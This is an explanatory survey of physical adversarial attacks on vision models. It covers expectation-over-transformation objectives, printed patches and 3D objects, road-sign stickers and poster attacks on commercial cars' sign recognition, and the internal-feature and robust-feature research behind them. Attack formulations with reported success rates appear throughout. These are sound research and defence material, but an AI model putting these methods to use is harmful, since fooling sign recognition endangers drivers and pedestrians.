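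The shortcut can still be useful. The best attack that Dong and colleagues built with it fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average. This success does not show that networks respond to shifts as a linear model would. Averaging over shifts also does not force a perturbation to be coarse if the network has filters that detect the same fine pattern in many positions.

### The turtle and the baseball

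Athalye and colleagues attacked the Inception v3 classifier, choosing target classes at random. They mainly measured "adversariality", the share of sampled conditions in which the classifier outputs the target class.

| Test | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated conditions | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 textured 3D objects, simulated conditions | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
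| Printed turtle (target: rifle), 100 photos | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball (target: espresso), 100 photos | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The flat images were changed fairly mildly, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, while the 3D objects could turn to any orientation. For the two printed objects, the simulation also included camera noise and brightness between half and double the normal level. It allowed errors of up to 30% in the strength of each colour because the 3D printer's colours varied between prints. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

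Printing may not explain the baseball's lower score. Scores for the simulated objects had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, so 59% would not have been unusual even without printing. The turtle experiment also tested rotation thoroughly but barely tested distance. In the simulation, the camera's distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, and the photographers simply walked around the objects and moved them up and down.

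### Why wider ranges need larger perturbations

Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, an image needs less change to stay adversarial under rotations of up to 30 degrees than under rotation, shifting and resizing together.

In the linear model, raising the score by an average of $m$ requires a perturbation of length at least $m/\lVert\bar g\rVert$. Patterns that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so $\lVert\bar g\rVert$ tends to shrink as the conditions become more varied, and the required length grows. If the patterns cancel completely, no perturbation is large enough. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

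Their measurements agree with this, at least in direction. The average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the 3D objects than for the flat images, although $\lambda$ also differed between the two experiments.

A patch can already have any pixel values, so making it work in more conditions mainly requires making it larger. Yuan and Zhang found that larger patches succeeded more often, but every size they tried still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. A penalty on the size of pixel changes made little difference. Widening the range of simulated conditions helped at first, but widening it further brought no consistent gain.

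Designers usually add other requirements. Bagley and colleagues consider it vital to optimise for properties such as printability and smoothness, because patches optimised for attack strength alone are hard to make or fail in real conditions. These requirements don't always weaken the attack much. Yuan and Zhang varied the weight on printable colours from zero to five times their usual setting without systematically weakening the attack, and more smoothing slightly helped at some distances. Woo and Lee, however, found a trade-off between printability and attack strength, and an intermediate penalty worked best.

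### Averaging over scenes and positions

Brown and colleagues adapted EOT for the toaster sticker by averaging over more things. Their patch $\hat p$ solves

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P\big(y^*\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\big],$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into a scene $x$ at location $l$, after rotating and resizing it according to $t$. Every step uses different background images, so the patch cannot rely on a banana, or anything else in particular, being next to it. The basic version has no penalty for visible change. To test a patch, they pasted it at random positions into 400 images for each patch size. It beat a photograph of a real toaster by a wide margin.

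A linear model does not easily explain these results. In such a model, the effects of almost any pattern in a patch cancel out when averaged over all the positions where the patch may land, so the best patch is close to a single flat colour. The toaster patch, however, is full of detail, and a detailed pattern can work in so many positions only if the network responds to it in much the same way wherever it appears.

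Averaging did not make the sticker immune to everything. The printing instructions advise keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

### Road signs and real photographs

A simulation covers only the effects that its designer thought to include. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore added real photographs to the average. They photographed road signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and varied the photos further in software by cropping, brightening and warping them. Their method minimises

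$$\lambda\lVert M_x\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M_x\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

The mask $M_x$ confines the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign, NPS is the non-printability score, and $X^V$ is the set of real and altered photos. $T_i$ warps the perturbation to match the sign's position in photo $i$. In the last term, $J$ measures how far the classifier's answer is from the target class, so lower values are better for the attack.

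To decide where to put the stickers, the team first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The changes were concentrated in the regions where the classifier was most vulnerable, so the team put the stickers there.

In the main tests, the team used two small classifiers it had trained on American and German road signs. The team counted a photo only if the classifier correctly identified a clean sign from the same distance and angle.

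| Attack on a stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photos | Video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with subtle changes | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.67% | – |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

An attack succeeded if the classifier reported a particular speed limit. Each figure for the stationary tests comes from just 15 combinations of distance and angle, which included angles beyond 30 degrees only at five feet. The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15, all at five or ten feet, and worked in every photo from 15 to 40 feet. Lost detail cannot explain failures at close range. The camera must have captured the pattern clearly, and the pattern must have had the wrong effect on the classifier.

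The team also cropped every photo by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With looser, partly random crops, the abstract stickers' success rate fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. An object detector has to find the sign in the whole scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues found that these signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to attack the detector YOLO. Averaging over photographs had made the stickers robust to changes of view for the model in the objective, but not effective against a different kind of model.

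Eykholt and colleagues argued that purely synthetic conditions can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues replied that collecting photographs for every attack is expensive and hard to extend to 3D objects. Neither team tried both approaches on the same object, so their success rates do not show which approach is better.

### When the simulation is wrong

EOT does not guarantee that a perturbation will work outside the sampled conditions, and a simulated condition can differ from the real one it stands for. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared simulated and real conditions. They printed patches that stop a YOLO detector from finding objects, placed them in a fixed indoor scene, changed one condition at a time, and reproduced each change in software.

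The printed and digital patches responded fairly similarly to changes in angle. Both tolerated tilts of about 40 degrees and lost their effect when turned more than 20 degrees in their own plane, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. But the digital patch worked equally well at every simulated brightness, while the printed one stopped working once the image became overexposed. Overexposure pushes bright and dark areas towards the same maximum value, and multiplying pixel values in software reproduces this only if the software also imposes the sensor's limit.

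Coloured light caused the largest mismatch. Schack and colleagues trained a small network to find the software settings that best imitated a coloured lamp. In one comparison, the detector's average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 under the imitation, so the imitation greatly overstated the patch's effectiveness.

Simulated geometry can also be misleading. Flat warping greatly overestimated success in Yuan and Zhang's close-ups at steep angles, which they attribute to the warping software keeping the patch's frontal appearance where a real patch would be heavily foreshortened. Beyond three metres the same software underestimated success, predicting 14% near head-on when the real rate was 25%. Over all views it predicted 52% and the real rate was 45%, so a reasonable overall average can hide large errors at particular views.

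*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a gap between simulated and physical attacks on robot-control models, and attributes it to clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective in real scenes. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing videos from the two settings, which differ in all of these ways at once.

### Sign recognition in commercial cars

Cars on sale are a harder test because the attacker has no access to the model and a driver sees only the final reading. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tested them on four car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both stop-sign attacks tested on the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%,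 compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested their attacks on unfamiliar models.

Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car might detect it. EOT maximises an average, which is a much weaker requirement. If an attack had a 95% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it would work at all 20 only 36% of the time.

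Poor transfer between models probably also accounts for much of the failure. Memory cannot explain all of it, because all six attacks on the stop-sign reader failed in the one car without memory, and the two successful attacks were both on the same car, which had memory.

If a car's recognition system stores the signs it detects, an attacker needs only one detection to make it register a sign that does not exist. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of attack succeeded in 97% of runs on two commercial systems. That figure and the 6.67% measure different tasks on different sets of cars, so they do not show that cars became easier to fool.

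Ma and colleagues gave an image generator a prompt, such as a stop sign with a ghost painted on it, and adjusted the generator's inputs until a detector detected a stop sign. They then printed the image as a poster. In outdoor video from up to 30 metres away, fake speed-limit signs fooled the detector in at least 96% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness. The rate for fake stop signs fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night.

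Ma and colleagues say that images from a generator are already robust to physical conditions and so need fewer rounds of EOT. Their evidence is mostly that their attack took 27 minutes to make, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two methods that adjust individual pixels. They also applied random transformations during the search, so the experiment does not separate the generator's contribution from EOT's. If they are right, however, simulating many conditions is only one way to find robust patterns, and those patterns must share something that the averaging does not explain. Ma and colleagues describe the mechanisms behind their attack's robustness as "poorly understood".

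### What the objective leaves open

Expectation over transformation (EOT) lets an attacker find a perturbation that keeps working as conditions change. It does not specify which features inside the network the perturbation acts on, because its objective measures only the final probability of the target class and the visible change. Any set of features that raises this probability across the sampled conditions can satisfy the objective, so two textures with the same success rate could work through different features.

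When the classifier did not label the turtle "rifle", its most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery" instead of "espresso". One possible explanation is that the textures strengthened features that related classes share, such as the look of metal and gun parts. Another is that related classes have similar weights in the network's last layer, so their logits would rise together whichever earlier features the texture changed. Distinguishing these explanations requires taking measurements inside the network as the object turns.

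## How a network's features respond to changes of viewpoint and lighting

As the printed turtle turns in front of the camera, many activations inside the classifier change, yet the answer usually stays "rifle". Two properties of a network can produce this kind of stability. A response is invariant to a change in the image if its value stays the same. A group of responses is equivariant if it changes in a matching, predictable way, as when shifting the image shifts a whole map of activations by the same distance. With $x$ for the image, $g$ for the change and $f$ for the network up to some layer,

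$$\text{invariance: } f(gx)=f(x),\qquad \text{equivariance: } f(gx)=g\,f(x).$$

On the right of the second equation, $g$ rearranges activations instead of pixels. Equivariance preserves a perturbation's effect only if later layers respond to the rearranged activations as they do to the original ones. The evidence on both properties comes mainly from digital images, most of which were not attacked.

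### Shifts and fine textures

Convolution is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same filter at every position. If a sticker moves ten pixels to the right, the responses to it do too. Averaging a channel over the whole picture then discards the position. Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* by noting that the shifted map contains the same numbers in different places, so its sum is unchanged.

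This can preserve even a very fine texture. For example, the brightness along a row of pixels, measured from the average, might repeat the values 1, 0, −1, 0, and a filter might subtract from each pixel the one two places to its right.

| Position of the stripes | Filter outputs | Mean output | Mean after setting negatives to zero | Same, keeping every second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
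| Shifted by 1 pixel | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shifted by 2 pixels | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shifted by 3 pixels | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

As with the four offset filters in the earlier example, the rectifier stops the outputs from cancelling. Here one filter is enough because convolution applies it at every position. Its mean output is 0.5 regardless of the texture's phase (the position of its stripes).

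Some trained networks have individual units whose responses stay nearly the same when an image changes in certain ways. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, studied the classifier VGG-19. For each unit in one layer, they searched for images that differed as much as possible while keeping the unit's average activation above 90% of its maximum. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of the position or orientation of its lines. Another responded strongly only when a circular shape appeared in a particular place. All 256 units in the layer were more invariant than units in an untrained copy of the network, so the invariance came largely from training. It also depended on the network, because the corresponding layers of ResNet-50 showed far less invariance to phase.

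The last column of the table shows how the effect can be lost when a network discards some of its outputs, as most convolutional networks repeatedly do to save computation. If the network keeps only every second output, the same texture gives 1 or 0 depending on whether it has moved by an even or odd number of pixels. Averaging neighbouring outputs before discarding any would restore 0.5 at every shift, but later layers can make the response depend on position again. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a blurred dot gives the values 4, 4 at one position and 1, 6, 1 at another. The totals are equal, but a later unit with a threshold of 5 responds only to the second.

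### One-pixel shifts in trained networks

Azulay and Weiss measured how often moving a photograph by one pixel changes a classifier's top prediction, using 1,000 ordinary photographs. For two versions of ResNet-50, the prediction changed 6% and 14% of the time when images were cropped as in training, and 20% and 29% of the time when they were shrunk and placed on a black background. Sensitivity also grew with depth. For classifiers that used the output of early layers, the prediction changed less than 5% of the time on cropped images.

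Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly shifted crops, which is standard practice, teaches networks to ignore shifts mainly in images that resemble the training set. Shifting a typical image had a close to zero chance of changing the network's answer, but for unusual images the chance approached 30%. An adversarial patch is an unusual image, so a network that responds stably to ordinary objects may not respond stably to the patch.

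Newer models have the same weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. A random one-pixel shift changed the class that DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, assigned to 2.4% of images. They also used each model's summary of an image to find the most similar of 1,300 others from the same class. For 38% of images in DINOv2 and 43% in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, at least one shift of a single pixel changed the closest match. Several images may be almost equally similar, so a small change in the summary can be enough to change the match, but the result still shows that the summary can change while the class stays the same.

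Some networks are designed to be more stable when an image shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a transformer whose answers are about 99% consistent when an image shifts by fractions of a pixel and wraps around at the edges. It is also more stable than similar models under realistic shifts, but it needs more computation. Stability to shifts need not reduce accuracy. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) found that networks with more equivariant intermediate features tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

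A small shift of the image can also weaken an adversarial perturbation much more than it impairs recognition of the object. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) digitally attacked three models that answer questions about images. Shifting the attacked images by a few pixels greatly weakened the attacks, while accuracy on clean images stayed fairly stable. One of the models, LLaVA-1.5, cuts its input into squares 14 pixels wide. A 14-pixel shift weakened the attacks much less than a three-pixel shift, because it moved whole squares without changing the arrangement of pixels inside them. The three-pixel shift also brought the model's activations closer to those for the clean image. The attacks were not optimised to survive shifts, so this result is weak evidence about patches that were.

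### Brightness, colour and shadow

Some networks are exactly invariant to one kind of lighting change. Convolutions, pooling and rectifiers all have the property that doubling the input doubles the output, provided the network adds no constants (biases) along the way. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, use this to prove that multiplying a whole image by a positive constant $s$ multiplies every logit by $s$:

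$$z_c(sx)=s\,z_c(x).$$

The order of the classes cannot change, although the confidence can. Suppose the logits for a scene with a sticker are 10 for "toaster" and 5.4 for "banana", and no other class matters. The model is 99% confident in "toaster". If every pixel value halves, the logits become 5 and 2.7, and the confidence falls to 91%, but the answer is still "toaster".

Most networks do have biases, and these stay the same size as the image darkens. Suppose the banana logit is $5.4s + 1.5$ while the toaster logit is still $10s$. "Toaster" then loses to "banana" once pixel values fall below about a third of their original level. A bias towards "toaster" would instead help the sticker in dim light.

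Geng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without biases and multiplied the ImageNet test images by ever smaller constants:

| Pixel values multiplied by | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| 0.1 | 47.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.05 | 21.8% | 73.8% |

The network without biases was completely stable but 1.6 percentage points less accurate at normal brightness. Real dim light is a different test because it also makes sensor noise more prominent, and cameras partly compensate for the dimness with a longer exposure.

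Batch normalisation, a standard component of convolutional networks, also prevents features from scaling in proportion to an image's brightness. After training, it subtracts a fixed average recorded during training and divides by a fixed measure of spread. These values suit images of normal brightness, so in a dark image the subtraction removes too much. Vision transformers usually normalise each token by its own statistics instead, which cancels some changes in brightness. But most also add fixed numbers that encode each token's position, and these do not dim with the image.

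Coloured light multiplies the red, green and blue channels by different constants, so it can change even a bias-free network's prediction. A filter that subtracts blue from red gives 0.2 for a surface with red at 0.6 and blue at 0.4. If the lamp supplies half as much red light, the result is −0.1, which the rectifier sets to zero, so the feature disappears even though the surface is well lit and clearly recorded.

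A partial shadow scales the brightness of different parts of the scene by different constants and adds an edge where those parts meet. Suppose, in the sticker example, that the toaster logit comes entirely from the sticker and the banana logit entirely from the banana. A shadow that halves the light on the sticker alone lowers the toaster logit to 5, below the banana logit of 5.4, so the network's answer becomes "banana". If the shadow covers only the banana, the toaster logit leads by more than before.

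Training can make particular features tolerant of changes in lighting. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues used artificial curves to test units in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The units responded to curves largely regardless of brightness and colour, but tiny changes in a curve's orientation or curvature could change their activations by several standard deviations. A perturbation that acts through such units might therefore still work in dimmer light but fail after a slight rotation.

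### Rotation, size and 3D viewpoint

Convolution has no built-in equivariance to rotation or size, but networks learn some of it. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that many units in InceptionV1 are transformed copies of one another. For example, it has ten curve detectors that differ mainly in orientation, and rotating a curve lowers one detector's activation and raises the next one's. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Other families cover different colours. Many units in the middle layers come in mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts.

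Later units sometimes combine detectors for different versions of the same feature, such as rotated or flipped ones, into an invariant response. Curve detectors of all orientations feed into a circle detector, and detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed into one that responds to both. Olah and colleagues examined the weights of these connections and found that the pattern of weights rotates or flips along with the feature.

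A rotated patch might therefore keep its effect by activating a different member of each family of rotated features, as long as later layers combine the members. Olah and colleagues report that rotated copies become less prominent in the middle layers, so this mechanism may not extend to complex features. That would fit the narrow tolerance of real patches. Schack and colleagues' printed patches, for example, lost their effect when turned more than 20 degrees in their own plane. But the range of rotations used in designing a patch could also explain its tolerance, without any limit inside the network.

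Moving the camera around a solid object hides some surfaces and reveals others, so the new image can't be made by rearranging the old pixels. A network with full viewpoint invariance would give the same answer from every position. ResNet-50 falls well short of this. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) found several separate ranges of camera angle at which it did badly on a single unaltered object. They collected nearly 100,000 images from such viewpoints, and CLIP also performed poorly on them. The features a network uses to recognize an object can therefore fail at some viewpoints even when the object hasn't been altered.

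Internal features change with viewpoint as well. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) used features from one viewpoint to label the regions of a scene seen from others. Label quality fell fastest over the first changes of angle, then more slowly. It declined smoothly for CLIP and DINOv2, while some other models lost more quality at small angles.

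Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested whether such changes follow a rule. He rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere and kept the centre of each sphere at the same pixel while the camera moved. He then took the difference between a model's activations at the two spheres. As the viewing direction $\alpha$ changed, part of that difference moved around a circle, and the same two directions in activation space described the circle in every scene:

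$$\tilde h(\alpha)\approx W\begin{bmatrix}\cos\alpha\\ \sin\alpha\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the difference minus its average over the camera's path, and $W$ contains the two directions. This rule explained 69% of the variation in new scenes for DINOv2 and 54% for CLIP. In PixArt-α, an image generator that Ding examined more closely, the two directions barely changed when the light's position varied between scenes.

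The responses to the spheres changed with viewpoint in an orderly way, so they were closer to equivariant than invariant. No single rule worked for all the scanned household objects in any of the eight models, although each pair of objects had its own rule. Researchers who want to know how a sticker's features change with angle will probably have to measure them on the object it is attached to.

### Blur and clutter inside vision transformers

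Two recent studies looked inside vision transformers given imperfect images, but neither changed the viewpoint or lighting. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (June 2026) uses "adversarial" to mean ordinary blur and noise, not optimised attacks. It fine-tuned separate copies of the classifier ViT-B/16, each on 10,000 images with one type and strength of corruption. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made almost no difference on noisy images, and training on noise made almost no difference on blurred ones.

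To see where the improvement arose, the researchers applied the model's final classifier to the summary token after every layer. In the copies of the model with extra training, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer. They also used sparse autoencoders on the next-to-last layer to compare the features of each image with those of its blurred version. The similarity scores had almost the same distribution before and after the extra training. The model had become better at classifying blurred images, but its late features had not become noticeably more stable under blur. However, a change in the few features that decide the class might not show up in an overall similarity score.

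Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, trained a transformer to locate a rising or falling tone in a spectrogram, a picture of sound. The "distortions" were axis labels, titles and colour bars. When Bahador switched off one attention head at a time, the model's error rose by an average of 0.11% for heads in the first three layers and 0.34% for heads in layer 6. Some early heads attended to text or edges that were irrelevant to the task, while several later ones attended only to the tone. All these increases in error are small, perhaps because other heads can compensate for a missing one. The results suggest that a network can respond to clutter internally with little effect on its output.

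### The margin between the target and the true object

A perturbation can inherit the stability of the features it activates. If a patch works through texture units that ignore phase, for example, its effect should survive small shifts for the same reason that those units' responses do. This is an inference from ordinary images, and it covers only half of the problem, because the features of the true object change with the conditions too. For a targeted attack under conditions $c$, the quantity that matters is the margin

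$$m(c)=z_{\text{target}}(c)-z_{\text{true}}(c).$$

For the attack to succeed, the margin between the target and true-class logits must be positive, and the target must also beat every other class. A patch can fail even when its own features stay at full strength, if the true object becomes easier to recognise. It can also succeed when its features weaken, provided the object's features weaken more. The two logits are not independent, since a patch may lower the true class's logit by drawing attention away from the object.

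The graffiti stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign fooled the network except at close range. The closest photographs showed the word "STOP" most clearly, so the network's features for the sign itself may have strengthened faster than the stickers' effect as the camera approached. Alternatively, the stickers may have activated different features at close range.

Photographing the same sign with and without the stickers from each position could distinguish between these explanations. Within each pair of photographs, the difference in logits would measure the stickers' effect on both classes, and the difference in activations would show which features had changed. None of the studies of internal features described here made these measurements on a physical attack.

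## Whether physical attacks use robust and recognisable features

An influential account of adversarial examples divides the features a network learns into robust ones, which survive small changes to the image, and non-robust ones, which do not. This suggests that a perturbation will still work when photographed if it uses robust features, but not if it uses non-robust ones. The evidence for the account comes from digital images, and only a few physical experiments are relevant to it.

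### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature broadly, as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. They work with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and rescale every feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some $\rho>0$

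$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho .$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker adds the worst change $\delta$ from a stated set $\Delta$, so that for some $\gamma>0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second, even with $\gamma=0$.

The second condition is easy to calculate for a weighted sum of pixels, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the worst change lowers $y\,f(x)$ by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A feature whose average agreement with the label is 0.5 is robust if the attacker can lower that average by at most 0.2, since it stays positive at 0.3. If the attacker can lower it by 0.9, the average becomes −0.4 and the feature points to the wrong class.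 Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the robust feature.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier output that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might be labelled "horse", for example. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

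| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, same target for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, which is the most striking, the new network was right 43.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. If every dog is labelled "horse", all the training images labelled "horse" look like some other animal. A network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs horses and get almost every test image wrong. The new network must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real horses.

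Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with some resistance to attack.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses the same idea to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Of the five network designs tested, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for ResNet-50.

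### Objections to the account

A perturbation can contain faint traces of robust features, and a network might learn from those rather than from non-robust ones. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only provably robust features. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images, so some of the original result comes from robust features. With fixed targets, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so robust features do not explain the result of that more striking experiment.

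*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples use no generally useful features. Nakkiran built perturbations that pushed one network towards the wrong class while pushing ten similar networks towards the right one. They fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as standard perturbations (99.6%), but fooled newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard ones. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations, accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5%, against 23.7% with standard perturbations.

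Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that gives the same values on all natural images but flips on slightly altered ones. This function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, so every set of images has such features, whether or not any network learns them.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never meant to deny that some adversarial examples are "bugs". They argue that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit features that help with ordinary images. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether a particular perturbation exploits a bug or a useful feature.

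*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later questioned how useful non-robust features are. Li and colleagues built training sets containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which use no labels. They then divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four ways of training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways.

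Li and colleagues raise doubts about the robust features too. Networks trained on "robust" images often failed under a stronger attack than Ilyas and colleagues had used. In one comparison, accuracy fell to 12.37% when the attacker could change pixels by four brightness steps out of 255. Training a new network on images that preserve the features an adversarially trained network uses therefore does not necessarily make the new network robust.

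*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

None of these experiments used a camera, so Nakkiran's results do not show how well his perturbations would work when printed. They may well be fragile, because they depend on details that similar networks do not share.

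### Robust to pixel changes or robust to the camera

The definition of a robust feature depends on the set $\Delta$. In almost all of this work, $\Delta$ contains every small change to the pixels, including changes that no camera would produce, and excludes nearly everything that happens when someone moves the camera or turns on a lamp. A definition for physical attacks would replace $x+\delta$ with $t(x)$, the image under viewing condition $t$:

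$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{t\in T}\,y\,f(t(x))\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A feature can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, the result of the red-minus-blue filter from the previous section fell from 0.2 to −0.1 when the lamp supplied half as much red light. An attacker who may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03, can lower the result only from 0.2 to 0.14. The feature is therefore robust in the usual sense but not to coloured light.

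The opposite case is a faint, fine texture with a contrast of four brightness steps. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight steps can erase the texture or add it to an object that lacks it, so a feature that detects it is non-robust. Yet if the network responds to the texture the same way at every position, shifting the camera sideways leaves the feature unchanged.

Whole networks show the same gap after adversarial training, which helps them withstand small pixel changes but can make them worse at recognising objects in fog or at low contrast. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that small pixel changes are only a very small part of what models should withstand.

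### Why a patch could use non-robust features and still survive

On this account, standard perturbations work by changing non-robust features. Printing and photographing an image also changes its pixels, which tends to disturb those features and undo the attack. Robust features withstand such changes, so a physical attack that adds the robust features of another class should keep working.

This fits the faint perturbations that Kurakin and colleagues printed, many of which failed in photographs. It is less convincing for patches, because a patch can contain a non-robust feature at far higher strength than any natural image does. In the linear example, changing every pixel by 8 steps in the worst direction moves the feature by $8\lVert w\rVert_1$, with pixel values now counted in brightness steps. Now consider a patch that covers one sixteenth of the image and moves its pixels by 127 steps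 from mid-grey. If the weights are spread evenly, the patch moves the feature by

$$\frac{127}{16}\lVert w\rVert_1\approx 7.9\,\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The patch affects the feature about as much as the faint perturbation does, but its pattern has sixteen times the contrast, so the same sensor noise degrades it far less. If the pattern is also coarse enough to survive blur, a patch can use a non-robust feature and still work when photographed. A physical patch's success is therefore not in itself evidence that it uses robust features.

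### Covering one object's features with another's

Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack around the hypothesis. They blend features of the target class into a photograph of another object, rather than adding a patch, and try to place them over the features a network uses to recognise that object.

They start with an image of the target class and an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a code and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. They adjust the code $z$ until several classifiers $M_i$ recognise the decoded image as the target $y_t$ even with noise $\delta$ added:

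$$z_t=\arg\min_z\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(M_i(D(z)+\delta),\,y_t\big),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Next they encode the clean photograph $x_c$ as $z_c$ and compute a map $S$ of the parts of the code that most affect the classifiers' answers. They weaken those parts, add the target's code, decode the mixture and blend it into the photograph:

$$x'=m\circ D\big(\alpha\circ z_t+(1-S)\circ z_c\big)+(1-m)\circ x_c .$$

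The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. An optimiser chooses the weights $\alpha$ and the mask $m$ to make the classifiers output the target while changing the photograph as little as possible. The attack increases the target logit's margin over the true-class logit by adding evidence for the target and removing evidence for the real object.

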